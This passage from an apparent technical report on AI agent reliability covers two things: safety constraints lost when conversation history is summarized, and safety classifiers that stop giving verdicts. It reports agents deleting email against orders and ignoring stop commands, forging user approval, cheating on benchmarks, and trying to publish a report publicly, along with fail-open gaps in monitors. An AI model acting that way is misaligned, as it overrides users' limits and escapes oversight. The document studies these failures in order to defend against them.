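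GLM-4.5-Air did almost as well on SWE-bench when the harness kept no recent turns word for word (66.0%) as when it kept two (66.4%), but this result may not carry over to the refund agent. A coding agent can reopen a file or rerun a test if the summary leaves something out, whereas the refund agent can recover a missing reference number only if the payment service offers a look-up.

### Decline before the limit

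A model's performance can also decline while the history still fits in its context window. In 2025, the software company Chroma named this "context rot" in a report of the same name. Cim and colleagues cite the report as evidence that models struggle with long histories that contain little relevant information. They also cite tests of 13 models with advertised windows of 128,000 to 2 million tokens. In the tests, accuracy stayed at or above 85% of its level on short texts only up to about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

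Length itself seems to cause some of the drop in performance on long inputs, beyond any difficulty the model has finding the relevant passage. Du and colleagues (2025) found that performance fell with length even when the model could repeat all the relevant evidence exactly. It also fell when they prevented the model from using the irrelevant text.

Those tests are more than a year old, and the evidence from 2026 is less direct. Cim and colleagues measured growing variation between summaries of the same history, which is one sign that models still handle long inputs less reliably. Li and colleagues found that the original GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks with a window of 160,000 tokens and no compaction, and 59.8% with 80,000 tokens and up to three compactions. The larger window gave no measurable advantage, even though it preserved the exact history. The model may have made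 poor use of the extra text, or few tasks may have needed it.

Larger models may cope better with full context windows. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches 1M-token context window on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% with a full million tokens on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can pick the right passage from several similar ones. The article presents this as evidence that performance holds up at that length, but without a score for short inputs, we can't tell whether it did.

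The shop has to choose between a long history that the model may use poorly and a summary that may leave things out. With fifty separate complaints, it can largely avoid this choice by starting a new conversation for each one, because the agent doesn't need the details of the first customer's lamp to answer the thirtieth. A typical case of four turns at 3,000 tokens each adds only 12,000 tokens of history.

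## Safety instructions lost when the history is summarized

The shop can start a new conversation for every complaint, but an agent sorting one huge mailbox has to stay in the same conversation and will probably replace its history with a summary. A limit the user set at the start then reaches the model only if the summary includes it.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was running on a Mac mini, had deleted her email against her instructions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox. In her request, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, she told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't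 action until I tell you to".

The same routine had worked for Yue for weeks on a small test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much bigger, and she wrote that its size triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction. The agent then began deleting emails. She told it to stop three times within about two minutes, but it continued, so she ran to the Mac mini to kill the processes by hand.

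Her screenshots support most of this, including the ignored messages, but they don't show how much she lost. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails.

This explanation is Yue's own diagnosis, and she wasn't certain of it. Another user suspected leftover instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed all she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The earlier job may also have contributed, since a summary could easily merge "archive old email" with "suggest what to delete". The text of the summary would settle much of this, but the published accounts don't include it.

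Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because she sent them afterwards. OpenClaw may not have passed them to the model in time, or the model may have failed to follow them.

### Why the goal survives and the limit doesn't

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the prompts that two common systems use to request a summary. Anthropic's default prompt asks for whatever would help the agent continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The goal of clearing an inbox obviously helps with the next step, but an instruction to wait is less obviously helpful because the agent can continue without it.

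The goal also leaves traces throughout the history. Every email the agent lists and every suggestion it makes is about clearing the inbox, so a summarizer could infer the goal even if it missed the original request. A prohibition leaves almost no trace when the agent obeys it, because the forbidden action never appears in the history. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, make a related point about coding agents, which can reopen their files after compaction but can't look up a rule the user gave only in conversation.

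Omitting a user's limit from the summary can also change the agent's goal. In one of Wang and colleagues' test sessions, the user asked the agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user prompted the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

Summaries can omit many constraints even when the prompt asks for them. This happened with the prompt that OpenClaw uses, called Pi, which has a separate heading for constraints and preferences, and with Salle and colleagues' prompt, which asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

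### Reproducing the case

Wang and colleagues built a mailbox of 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens and gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b nearly the same request as Yue's. The harness used OpenClaw's prompt to compact the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent only messages such as "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

The researchers ran the agent up to compaction 20 times and continued each run five times, each time with a different phrase, for 100 sessions in total. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any run, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

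The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary lost it. The difference is large, but the 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide. The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, but it can't show that compaction caused her particular loss.

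### How often constraints survive

The same study sorts constraints into five categories:

| Category | What it limits | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but let the user send them |
| Information | What it may read, reveal or pass on | Don't open files in the confidential folder |
| Process | How it reaches a result | Always search the web before answering |
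| Preference | Which of several valid options it picks | Use metric measurements |
| Output | The form of its answers | Reply only in bullet points |

One of the action constraints doesn't protect the user. It tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation, so losing it could make the agent more careful.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 constraints and added each one to the first user message of 150 long histories. The histories consisted of tool use, online research or ordinary chat. Another model then judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and a human checker agreed with it on all 50 summaries in a sample. These are the shares that survived:

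| Summarizer and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
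| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The histories had about 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini, which the researchers tested on fewer examples. With an eighth method that deletes individual tokens, the average is 17%. That average poorly predicts what a given agent will lose, because the results range from 0% to 98%.

The chat results are probably too pessimistic for most agents, because the researchers made each chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations. There is less reason for a summary to keep an instruction from the first conversation if the user has since changed the subject many times. The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports, and no summarizer kept more than 28.6% of them.

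Process constraints survived least often overall. Preferences did better with most of the models, but even the best average for any category, 36% for preferences with gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, means that nearly two thirds disappeared. (GPT-5.4-mini isn't part of that comparison.)

Constraints survive much more often when the history is short, with up to about 90% surviving in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. As in Cim and colleagues' tests, the summaries grow far more slowly than the history, so a constraint in a long history competes with more material for space in the summary. Survival also depends on where the constraint appears. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36% of constraints survived from the start of a 100,000-token tool-use history, compared with 80% from the end. Halving the history raised the survival rate at the start to 59% and barely changed the rate at the end.

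Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive summarization by changing how they word it. With the same summarizer, calling an instruction important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%, and also adding "For the rest of this session" didn't raise it further. Repeating the instruction also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions.

### From a lost rule to a forbidden action

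A missing rule causes harm only if the agent then breaks it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) directly measures whether that happens. Each test begins with a company rule, such as a ban on email to outside addresses, followed by a series of harmless tasks. Then someone makes a request that would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checks the resulting tool call for a violation, so the main result doesn't depend on another model's judgment.

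Chen tested seven models on nine rules, three times each. With the rule in the full history, no model broke it. After one compaction, violations rose to 30% on average:

| Model | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59% |

When Chen never stated the rule, the models took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so compaction removed much of the rule's effect but not all of it. Five of the seven models broke the rules less often after compaction than without any rule. DeepSeek broke them more often after compaction, in 16 of 27 runs (59%) compared with 10 of 27 (37%). Chen suggests from this that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, but the difference could be chance.

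Compaction raised violations by 33 to 67 percentage points for five company rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, but by 0 to 14 points for four general safety rules. Models usually refuse to reveal a customer's Social Security number whether or not a rule forbids it. A model's training doesn't cover a particular shop's requirement that a manager approve refunds above $200, so an agent is likely to break that kind of rule once it is gone.

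The 30% also depends on how short the summaries are. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the rule survived 88% of the time instead of 23%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. The main experiment used a tight limit, so its result may be too high for ordinary summaries. But Chen's histories seem to have been short, at least in a follow-up test that used about 5,900 tokens, and Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses in long ones. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

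Where the harness stores the rule may matter most. Compaction had no effect on a rule in the system message, which most harnesses keep intact. Violations rose by 50 points for an instruction from the user, 45 for an entry in the agent's memory and 33 for a rule in a tool's result. The shop's permanent $200 limit is therefore fairly safe in the system instructions. But if an employee tells the agent halfway through a job not to refund a particular customer until she has phoned him, the summary could drop that instruction.

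Keeping the oldest turn as well as the newest ones reduced violations to zero, but only because Chen's rule was always in the oldest turn. This method wouldn't preserve the employee's message.

### Deletion or weaker attention

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context, because models may give too little weight to old text in a long history. The harness can restore a rule that the summary deleted. But if the rule is still there and the model gave it too little weight, the harness has to move it closer to the end of the context or shorten the history, so compaction might even help.

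Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the same tool-use histories. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120b complied with six constraints, first when it chose between two answers and then when it was free to write a response or call a tool:

| What the model received | Two answers | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 43% | 28% |
| Full history with the constraint at the start | 66% | 73% |
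| Summary of the history with the constraint | 49% | 32% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 97% | 99.7% |

In the free-response test, compliance was 26 points lower with the constraint at the start of the full history than with it at the end of a summary. The full history had no text missing, so distance and length probably account for most of that gap. Summarizing the history lowered compliance by another 42 points, almost to its level without any constraint. These figures exclude answers that the judge couldn't classify. In the test with two fixed answers, the first gap was the larger one, at 31 points, and summarizing lowered compliance by another 17.

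A weaker model can overlook a constraint that is still in its context. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied in 46% of cases when the full history included the constraint and in 45% when it didn't, so the constraint had practically no effect. After compaction, compliance rose to 60%, perhaps because the surviving constraints were now in a short text.

Chen tested the effect of deletion alone on GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule when it had the uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and never when he put the rule back into the same summary. The two summaries differed only in the rule, so its absence caused the violations. A history of 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out an effect of length, though Chen uses the result to do so. Gamage (2026), whose work Chen cites, found that models follow prohibitions less reliably as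 a conversation grows, even without compaction.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each figure is the share of 15 runs that broke a rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM did well in the main test largely because of its own summaries. When it worked from another model's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. Chen concludes that the summarizer, rather than the agent, drives the failure. The first row doesn't fit that conclusion so well, because violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted, so a cautious model can partly make up for a lost rule.

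The inbox experiment suggests a third cause besides weak attention and lost text. No deletions occurred before compaction, when the instruction could be nearly 100,000 tokens back, so weak attention alone didn't cause them. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so lost text can't fully explain the deletions either. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote a statement that looked like the user's approval and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same response.

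### Stronger models and real coding sessions

A team that tracks only how many tasks its agent completes may never notice that safety instructions have been lost. Salle and colleagues ran long programming and research tasks with four models, setting the threshold for compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The threshold made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it compacted most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely compacted.

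Summarizing affected the rules much more than the scores. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet or base its work on the reference. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Part of that increase arose because the GPT models, which lost more rules, also summarized more often and so produced more of the later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51.

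The researchers then examined 44 real sessions between users and Claude Code, which contained 269 constraints. The summaries kept 81% of them. They dropped 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of instructions on what to leave alone. A second judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19% and found the same broad pattern.

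These sessions are a better guide to current coding agents than Wang and colleagues' 17%, because the summaries came from a widely used product and the constraints were part of the user's work. Even so, losing more than a third of the instructions on what to avoid is a lot for an agent that works unattended.

It is much less clear how often these losses lead to violations. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). In the programming benchmark, after Salle and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction, agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept one in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both datasets, but either difference could be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim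 that the losses caused the violations. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 cheated, it had broken a rule before any compaction.

The contrast with Chen's results mostly comes from how often an occasion arises. The share of constraints that a summary drops and the agent then violates is

P(dropped) × P(relevant again) × P(violated).

For the coding sessions, that is roughly 0.19 × 0.50 × 0.29, or about 3% of all constraints. Chen's tests always end with a request that breaks the rule, which sets the middle term to 1. They measure how dangerous it is to lose a rule when an occasion to break it arises, and the coding sessions give a rough idea of how often one arises. Nearly four times as many of the violated constraints in those sessions had been kept in the summary as had been dropped from it. A perfect summary would therefore have prevented only a minority of the violations.

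### Ways to preserve constraints

| Remedy | Measured effect | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the summarizer to keep all constraints | Survival in chats rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another | Most constraints still disappear |
| Repeat the instruction once after compaction | Sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 | The agent may disobey it |
| Extract constraints and store them separately | 90% to 95% survived, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% | Unusual or implicit constraints |
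| Re-insert a rule after every compaction | Violations fell from 30% to 0% | The harness must have the rule in words it can quote |
| Enforce the rule in the harness | Not tested in these studies | Rules that code can't check, and actions by another route |
| Ask again before an irreversible action | Not tested in these studies | The person may be away or approve without reading |

Wang and colleagues' extractor is a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that reads each new user message and records any instruction meant to last. The harness keeps a list of these instructions outside the conversation, so the summarizer never rewrites it, and adds the list after each summary. The extra work took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history, even with hundreds of user messages.

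The test was fairly easy for the extractor, however, because each constraint began by default with "For the rest of this session", which marks it as lasting. Yue's request contained no such phrase. The extractor also reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a document. The procedure only adds to the list, so if the user later approves the deletions, the old instruction to wait stays there, and the model has to infer that it no longer applies.

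Chen's method, called constraint pinning, re-inserts the exact wording of a rule after each compaction and checks that it is still present. The rule, about 47 tokens long, still worked when Chen placed it among 15 other rules. Pinning it didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

With pinning, Chen's agents committed no violations in 189 runs, yet agents deleted emails in 13% of Wang and colleagues' sessions after a reminder. These results are compatible because each of Chen's runs ends with one decision, whereas an agent sorting a mailbox has many chances to go wrong. If a session contained 100 such chances, each with the same independent risk, a 13% failure rate would mean a risk of about 0.14% per decision. At that risk, 189 single decisions would produce no violations about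 77% of the time. The reminder also appeared only once, so it moved further back in the context as the session continued. Repeating the rule next to each risky request might work better, but neither study tested that.

A rule enforced by the harness still applies after a summary has lost the instruction. Chen's grading software detects a violation from the arguments of the tool call, such as the recipient's address or the price. If the harness ran the same check before the call, it would block every violation the study counted.

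But the check has to cover every route to the action. The screenshots Willison describes show OpenClaw running commands to clear out old email. Blocking an email tool's delete function might not have stopped a command that reached the mailbox another way. It would be safer to give the agent an email login that can read messages but can't delete them, and to grant further access only after the user approves the suggestions.

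Asking the user to confirm again suits actions that are sometimes right, such as deleting email. The harness has to collect the answer itself, because a request in the chat doesn't protect the user if the agent can write its own approval or ask and delete in the same response. As with refund approvals, permission to delete 40 newsletters shouldn't cover the rest of the inbox. The harness could also require a new confirmation for the first deletion after each compaction, when an instruction is most likely to have just disappeared. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, that would have stopped all 30 sessions before they lost an email, provided the user read the request.

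People who receive too many confirmation requests may start to approve them without looking. The shop can reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. For instance, the agent could move emails to a trash folder that nobody empties for 30 days, and ask for confirmation only before the folder is emptied.

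## Safety checks that stop answering

A classifier that reviews the agent's actions is usually a remote model too, so it can fail in the same four ways as the agent's own model. When it fails, the harness has an action ready to execute, such as a refund or an email, but no decision on whether to allow it.

### How a check fails to give a verdict

| Hazard | What happens to the check | Does waiting help? |
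|---|---|---|
| Outage or timeout | No verdict arrives before the harness stops waiting | Usually, once the service recovers |
| Rate limit | The provider refuses the review request | Usually, unless the budget is used up |
| Malformed answer | The verdict breaks off or doesn't fit the expected format | A new attempt often works |
| Full context window | The conversation is too long for the classifier | No, something has to shorten it first |

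The harness's own timeout can cause many of the missing verdicts. Suppose 1% of verdicts take longer than two seconds even when the service is healthy. A harness that stops waiting after two seconds would get no verdict on 100 of every 10,000 actions.

A harness can also fail open by accident. If the classifier answers `safe` or `unsafe` and the harness blocks an action only when the answer is `unsafe`, an empty or broken answer lets the action through. The harness can prevent this by running an action only when the answer is exactly `safe`. Both versions behave the same when the classifier works, so the developer has to test what happens when it doesn't.

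### What existing products do

Algolia, a search company that also offers tools for building agents, designed its guardrails to fail open. A separate model classifies each user message and each agent reply. If that model times out, returns an error or hits a rate limit, the text goes through, so that a guardrail outage doesn't disrupt the agent.

Algolia's test area shows an error when the check fails, but in production the check fails silently. Algolia's listed causes include an expired API key and a wrong model name, both of which persist until someone fixes them. A shop whose key expired could run without guardrails until somebody tested them.

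TrueFoundry sells a gateway that passes requests between an application, its models and its tools. It leaves the decision to the customer, who chooses one of three settings described in TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*:

| Setting | The check finds a violation | The check itself fails |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

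TrueFoundry advises customers to start with Audit, switch to Enforce But Ignore On Error when the results look right, and use Enforce where they need strict compliance. If a customer stays on the second setting, the check fails open, which means it lets traffic through when the check itself has an error.

The gateway can check a tool call before the tool runs and check the result afterwards. Blocking at the second check hides the result but doesn't undo the action. If the check on the result of an $85 refund fails under Enforce, the gateway withholds the result from the model after the money has already gone. Without confirmation that the refund ran, the model might request it again. The harness could prevent this by telling the model that the refund ran but its details are unavailable.

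Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions that its classifier can't review. According to Anthropic, fixed rules that allow or forbid an action generally apply first. Most reads, and edits to files in the agent's working directory, then go ahead without a review, so they keep working when the classifier fails. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

Claude Code either sends its own requests to a classifier or asks Anthropic's server to review the actions as part of the agent's normal model requests. As of October 2026, Anthropic documents these responses to a missing verdict:

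| Problem | With a user present | Unattended run |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier is down, throttled or too slow | Blocks the action, and the agent usually retries | Same |
| Verdict is unreadable | Blocks the action, and a retry usually works | Same |
| Conversation is too long and Claude Code can't compact it | Asks the user to approve or deny the action | Doesn't run the action, but the run continues |
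| Server returns no verdict | Blocks the action, and ends the turn after ten such responses in a row | Blocks the action, and ends the run with an error after ten |

In May, Anthropic had Claude Code abort an unattended run when the conversation outgrew the classifier's window, because the conversation would only get longer and no retry could succeed. Claude Code now continues the run, so it can still do work that needs no review, such as reading the remaining files, but the run can finish with steps missing. If the refund agent worked this way, it could pay a customer, fail to send the email and move on to the next complaint, so the harness should list every skipped action in its final report.

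The limit of ten responses is also recent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code before version 2.1.280 blocked every action from a response that got no verdict but never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep proposing actions that could not run. The limit works best in a complete outage. If each response independently has a 50% chance of getting no verdict, it takes 2,046 responses on average to reach ten failures in a row. In a partial outage, the agent therefore mostly continues slowly, with many retries.

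The explanation an agent receives for a block also matters. A separate safety filter at Anthropic can reject the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Claude Code then blocks the action but tells the model that the block is not a judgment on the action and that it should continue with other tasks. Before version 2.1.225, the model received the same message as when the classifier found an action dangerous. A refund agent that received that message might tell a customer that the shop had rejected a valid claim.

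In Claude Code, a classifier normally reviews a subagent's work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. A report does little harm until the agent acts on it, and the classifier still reviews most of the later actions.

### What each policy costs

Suppose the agent's model is available 99.6% of the time and the check 99.4%, figures close to the uptimes of ChatGPT and claude.ai over the summer. If the two fail independently and the check fails closed, the agent can take reviewed actions for

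0.996 × 0.994 ≈ 0.990,

or 99.0% of the time. Over a 30-day month, the time in which it can't act rises from 2.9 hours to 7.2.

If the check fails open, the agent keeps its 99.6%, but some actions go through without a review. At 10,000 actions a day, the average is

10,000 × 0.006 = 60.

Unreviewed actions average 60 a day, but they are unevenly spread. If all of a month's failures came in one 4.3-hour outage, about 1,800 actions would go unreviewed in one afternoon and none on the other days. An agent that started sending wrong emails during that outage could send hundreds.

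How much danger this adds depends on how good the check is when it works. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, so it missed 11%. With a fail-open check of that quality, the share of dangerous actions that get through is

0.994 × 0.11 + 0.006 × 1 ≈ 0.115,

or 11.5%. Outages add only about half a percentage point. A shop that worries about dangerous actions in general would gain more from a better classifier than from a stricter policy on errors.

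That result depends on two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that dangerous actions are no more common during an outage than at other times, but agents improvise when something breaks. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If a wider outage had stopped both the drive and a fail-open classifier, the report could have become public.

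The calculation also assumes that the check soon recovers. If its key expires, a fail-open check reviews nothing. In one week, that leaves 70,000 actions unreviewed, more than ordinary outages would in three years. A fail-closed check would stop the agent's work within minutes, and somebody would fix the problem.

### Sharing a provider or a quota

The agent and its check often depend on the same provider. Let *a* be the share of time for which the agent's model is down, *b* the share for which the check is down, and *c* the share for which both are down. With a fail-closed check, the agent can act for

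1 − *a* − *b* + *c*

of the time. With a fail-open check, the agent acts without a review for *b* − *c* of the time. A larger overlap improves both figures, because an agent that is down can't take unreviewed actions:

| Arrangement | Fail-closed: time in which the agent can act | Fail-open: unreviewed actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 99.0% | 60 |
| Every outage of the agent's model also stops the check | 99.4% | 20 |
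| The agent has a reliable fallback model, but the check doesn't | 99.4% | 60 |

The last row shows why the check, and not only the agent, needs a fallback. During an outage at the usual provider, the agent switches to another company's model and keeps working, but its check still relies on the provider that is down. If the check fails open, every action the agent takes on the fallback model goes unreviewed, and this is the model whose behavior the shop knows least. If the check fails closed, the shop pays for a fallback model that can't issue a refund.

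The advantage of a shared provider also shrinks in a partial outage, because the agent's harness may retry more times than the check does. If 30% of requests fail at random, a harness that makes up to eleven attempts will almost always get an answer from the agent's model, but a check that makes only one will give no verdict 30% of the time. Giving the check three attempts would reduce that to 2.7%.

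If a safety check and an agent share a quota, a burst of work by the agent can exhaust it for both. When Claude Code sends separate classifier requests, each one contains part of the conversation and, on Enterprise plans and API accounts, counts towards the customer's token usage. Reviews on Anthropic's server need no separate requests.

Suppose half of the shop's 10,000 daily actions fall in two busy hours, and the provider throttles 10% of the review requests during those hours. A fail-open check then lets 500 actions through unreviewed each day. An uptime figure averaged over the day would understate the problem, because it would show only about 0.8% downtime. If the check fails closed, the agent receives 500 refusals and tries again. Each retry needs another model call and another review, which use up more of the quota. The shop could prevent this by reserving part of the limit for the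 check or by running the check on a model with a separate limit.

A safety check from a different provider can still depend on the same company as the agent's model. TrueFoundry runs its built-in content check itself, but that check relies on OpenAI's moderation service, and its checks for personal data and attacks use Microsoft's Azure. A company whose agent runs on OpenAI's models could choose TrueFoundry's content check and still depend on OpenAI for both the agent and the check.

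The ride-hailing company Uber runs its safety check itself rather than relying on an outside model provider. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) attributes this choice to speed, because models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces couldn't consistently answer within 100 milliseconds. Uber uses a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a median response time of 95 milliseconds. On a benchmark of 2,180 messages, it approved 4.7% of those it should have blocked and blocked about 3.7% of the legitimate ones.

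An outage at an AI company wouldn't stop Uber's check, though Uber's own servers can also fail. A small local model could also back up a stronger remote classifier, but it would need separate tests for that job, because Uber's check covers user requests and agent replies, not tool calls.

### Choosing by what can be undone

The best argument for failing open is that the check is only one layer of protection. Most actions are harmless, and stopping all of them when a secondary service is down can do more damage than the few harmful ones. For example, an agent might be unable to email a customer whose refund has already gone through. Frequent interruptions may also lead people to switch off their protection. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, although those users are reacting to the prompts rather than to failed classifiers.

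Failing closed is better when a single mistake could do serious harm or can't be undone. It also makes the fault easy to notice. Checks that don't use a model can fail closed too. For example, one of Anthropic's gateways blocks a request when it can't read its spending records, even though the customer may be well within the limit.

The shop doesn't have to choose one policy for everything. Let *p* be the chance that a working check would have rightly stopped the action, *H* the harm if the action goes ahead, and *D* the cost of holding it until the check recovers. Letting the action through is cheaper on average if

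*pH* < *D*.

Suppose the check rightly stops one routine email in 500. If a bad email costs the shop $200 in goodwill and a late one costs $1, the expected harm of sending it unchecked is $0.40, so the shop should send it. But if a mistaken recall notice to every customer would cost $50,000, then at the same one-in-500 chance the expected harm is $100, and the notice should wait unless the delay is itself dangerous.

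Nobody knows these amounts exactly, and *p* may rise during an outage, so reversibility is a useful rule of thumb:

| Action | If the check gives no verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Run it | It changes nothing |
| Save a draft or tag a case | Run it and review it later | The shop can undo it |
| Send an email the agent wrote | Hold it for a set time, then pass it to staff | The shop can't take it back, but a short delay costs little |
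| Issue a refund | Hold it, or ask an employee if the case is urgent | The shop may not recover the money |
| Stop work or hand the case to staff | Always allow it | The agent may need it to end the job safely |

Whether an action can be undone depends on what the tool does. Tagging a case is easy to undo unless the new tag starts an automatic payment. Looking up an order can also be risky if the agent may later email what it reads to someone else, so that email still needs a check.

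The actions in the last row should never depend on the safety check's verdict. If the check blocks every action and stopping counts as one, the agent can't stop properly. Claude Code exempts ending the conversation from the rules that forbid tools, as long as the model has at least one other tool it can call.

Stopping partway through a job can do harm, so the shop could pre-approve a few actions that the agent may still take, such as releasing a lamp reserved under the current job or sending the customer the fixed message "A colleague will confirm your refund tomorrow." An employee has already approved the wording and the agent can't change it, so the message doesn't need a classifier check. The harness should still limit how often the agent may use these actions, since repeated messages would annoy the customer.

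### A person as the fallback

When the classifier can't decide, the harness can ask a person, as Claude Code does when the conversation is too long. The most direct evidence on how well this might work, from Anthropic's August 2026 post, isn't encouraging.

The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for a coding study. They worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

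The testers stopped 6 commands that auto mode allowed, and auto mode stopped 800 that the testers allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful as they answered more prompts, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These are Anthropic's own figures, from its post announcing auto mode as the default. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in someone else's practice project. A developer who might lose a week of work, or a manager who has to explain a missing $240, would probably look more closely.

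Anthropic reports that in real use, users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Developers who choose manual approval may do riskier work, so the approval method doesn't necessarily explain the difference.

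None of this evidence comes from people who step in because a classifier has failed. They will have seen few prompts that day, which should help, and they might pay more attention if the prompt explains why it appeared. But they may also know less about the job after leaving the agent alone for hours. If they still caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions, asking them would stop about one in seven of those that a fail-open check would let through.

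Ten thousand actions a day is an average of 417 an hour. If each decision takes 30 seconds, every hour of an outage creates about three and a half hours of reviewing. Four employees could keep up, but they would soon reach the fiftieth prompt, after which the testers noticed very little. If the system sent only refunds above $50 to a person, one employee might manage them with some care.

The form of the question also seems to matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference shows that people engage with plans, though not that they spot more dangers in them, since people often reject a plan just because they want something different. During an outage, the shop could give an employee one list of ten held refunds, with each order's price next to the refund amount, instead of ten separate prompts.

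### Checks that run without the evidence

An error policy doesn't help when a safety check fails without returning an error. The check can stay online and respond quickly but approve everything, because it no longer receives the relevant information or because its warnings no longer reach the harness.

*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents this in public software for building and monitoring agents. In one example, from NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to language model applications, a detector searched the output for a forbidden pattern and correctly reported a match. The code that should then have blocked the output was missing, so the output went through.

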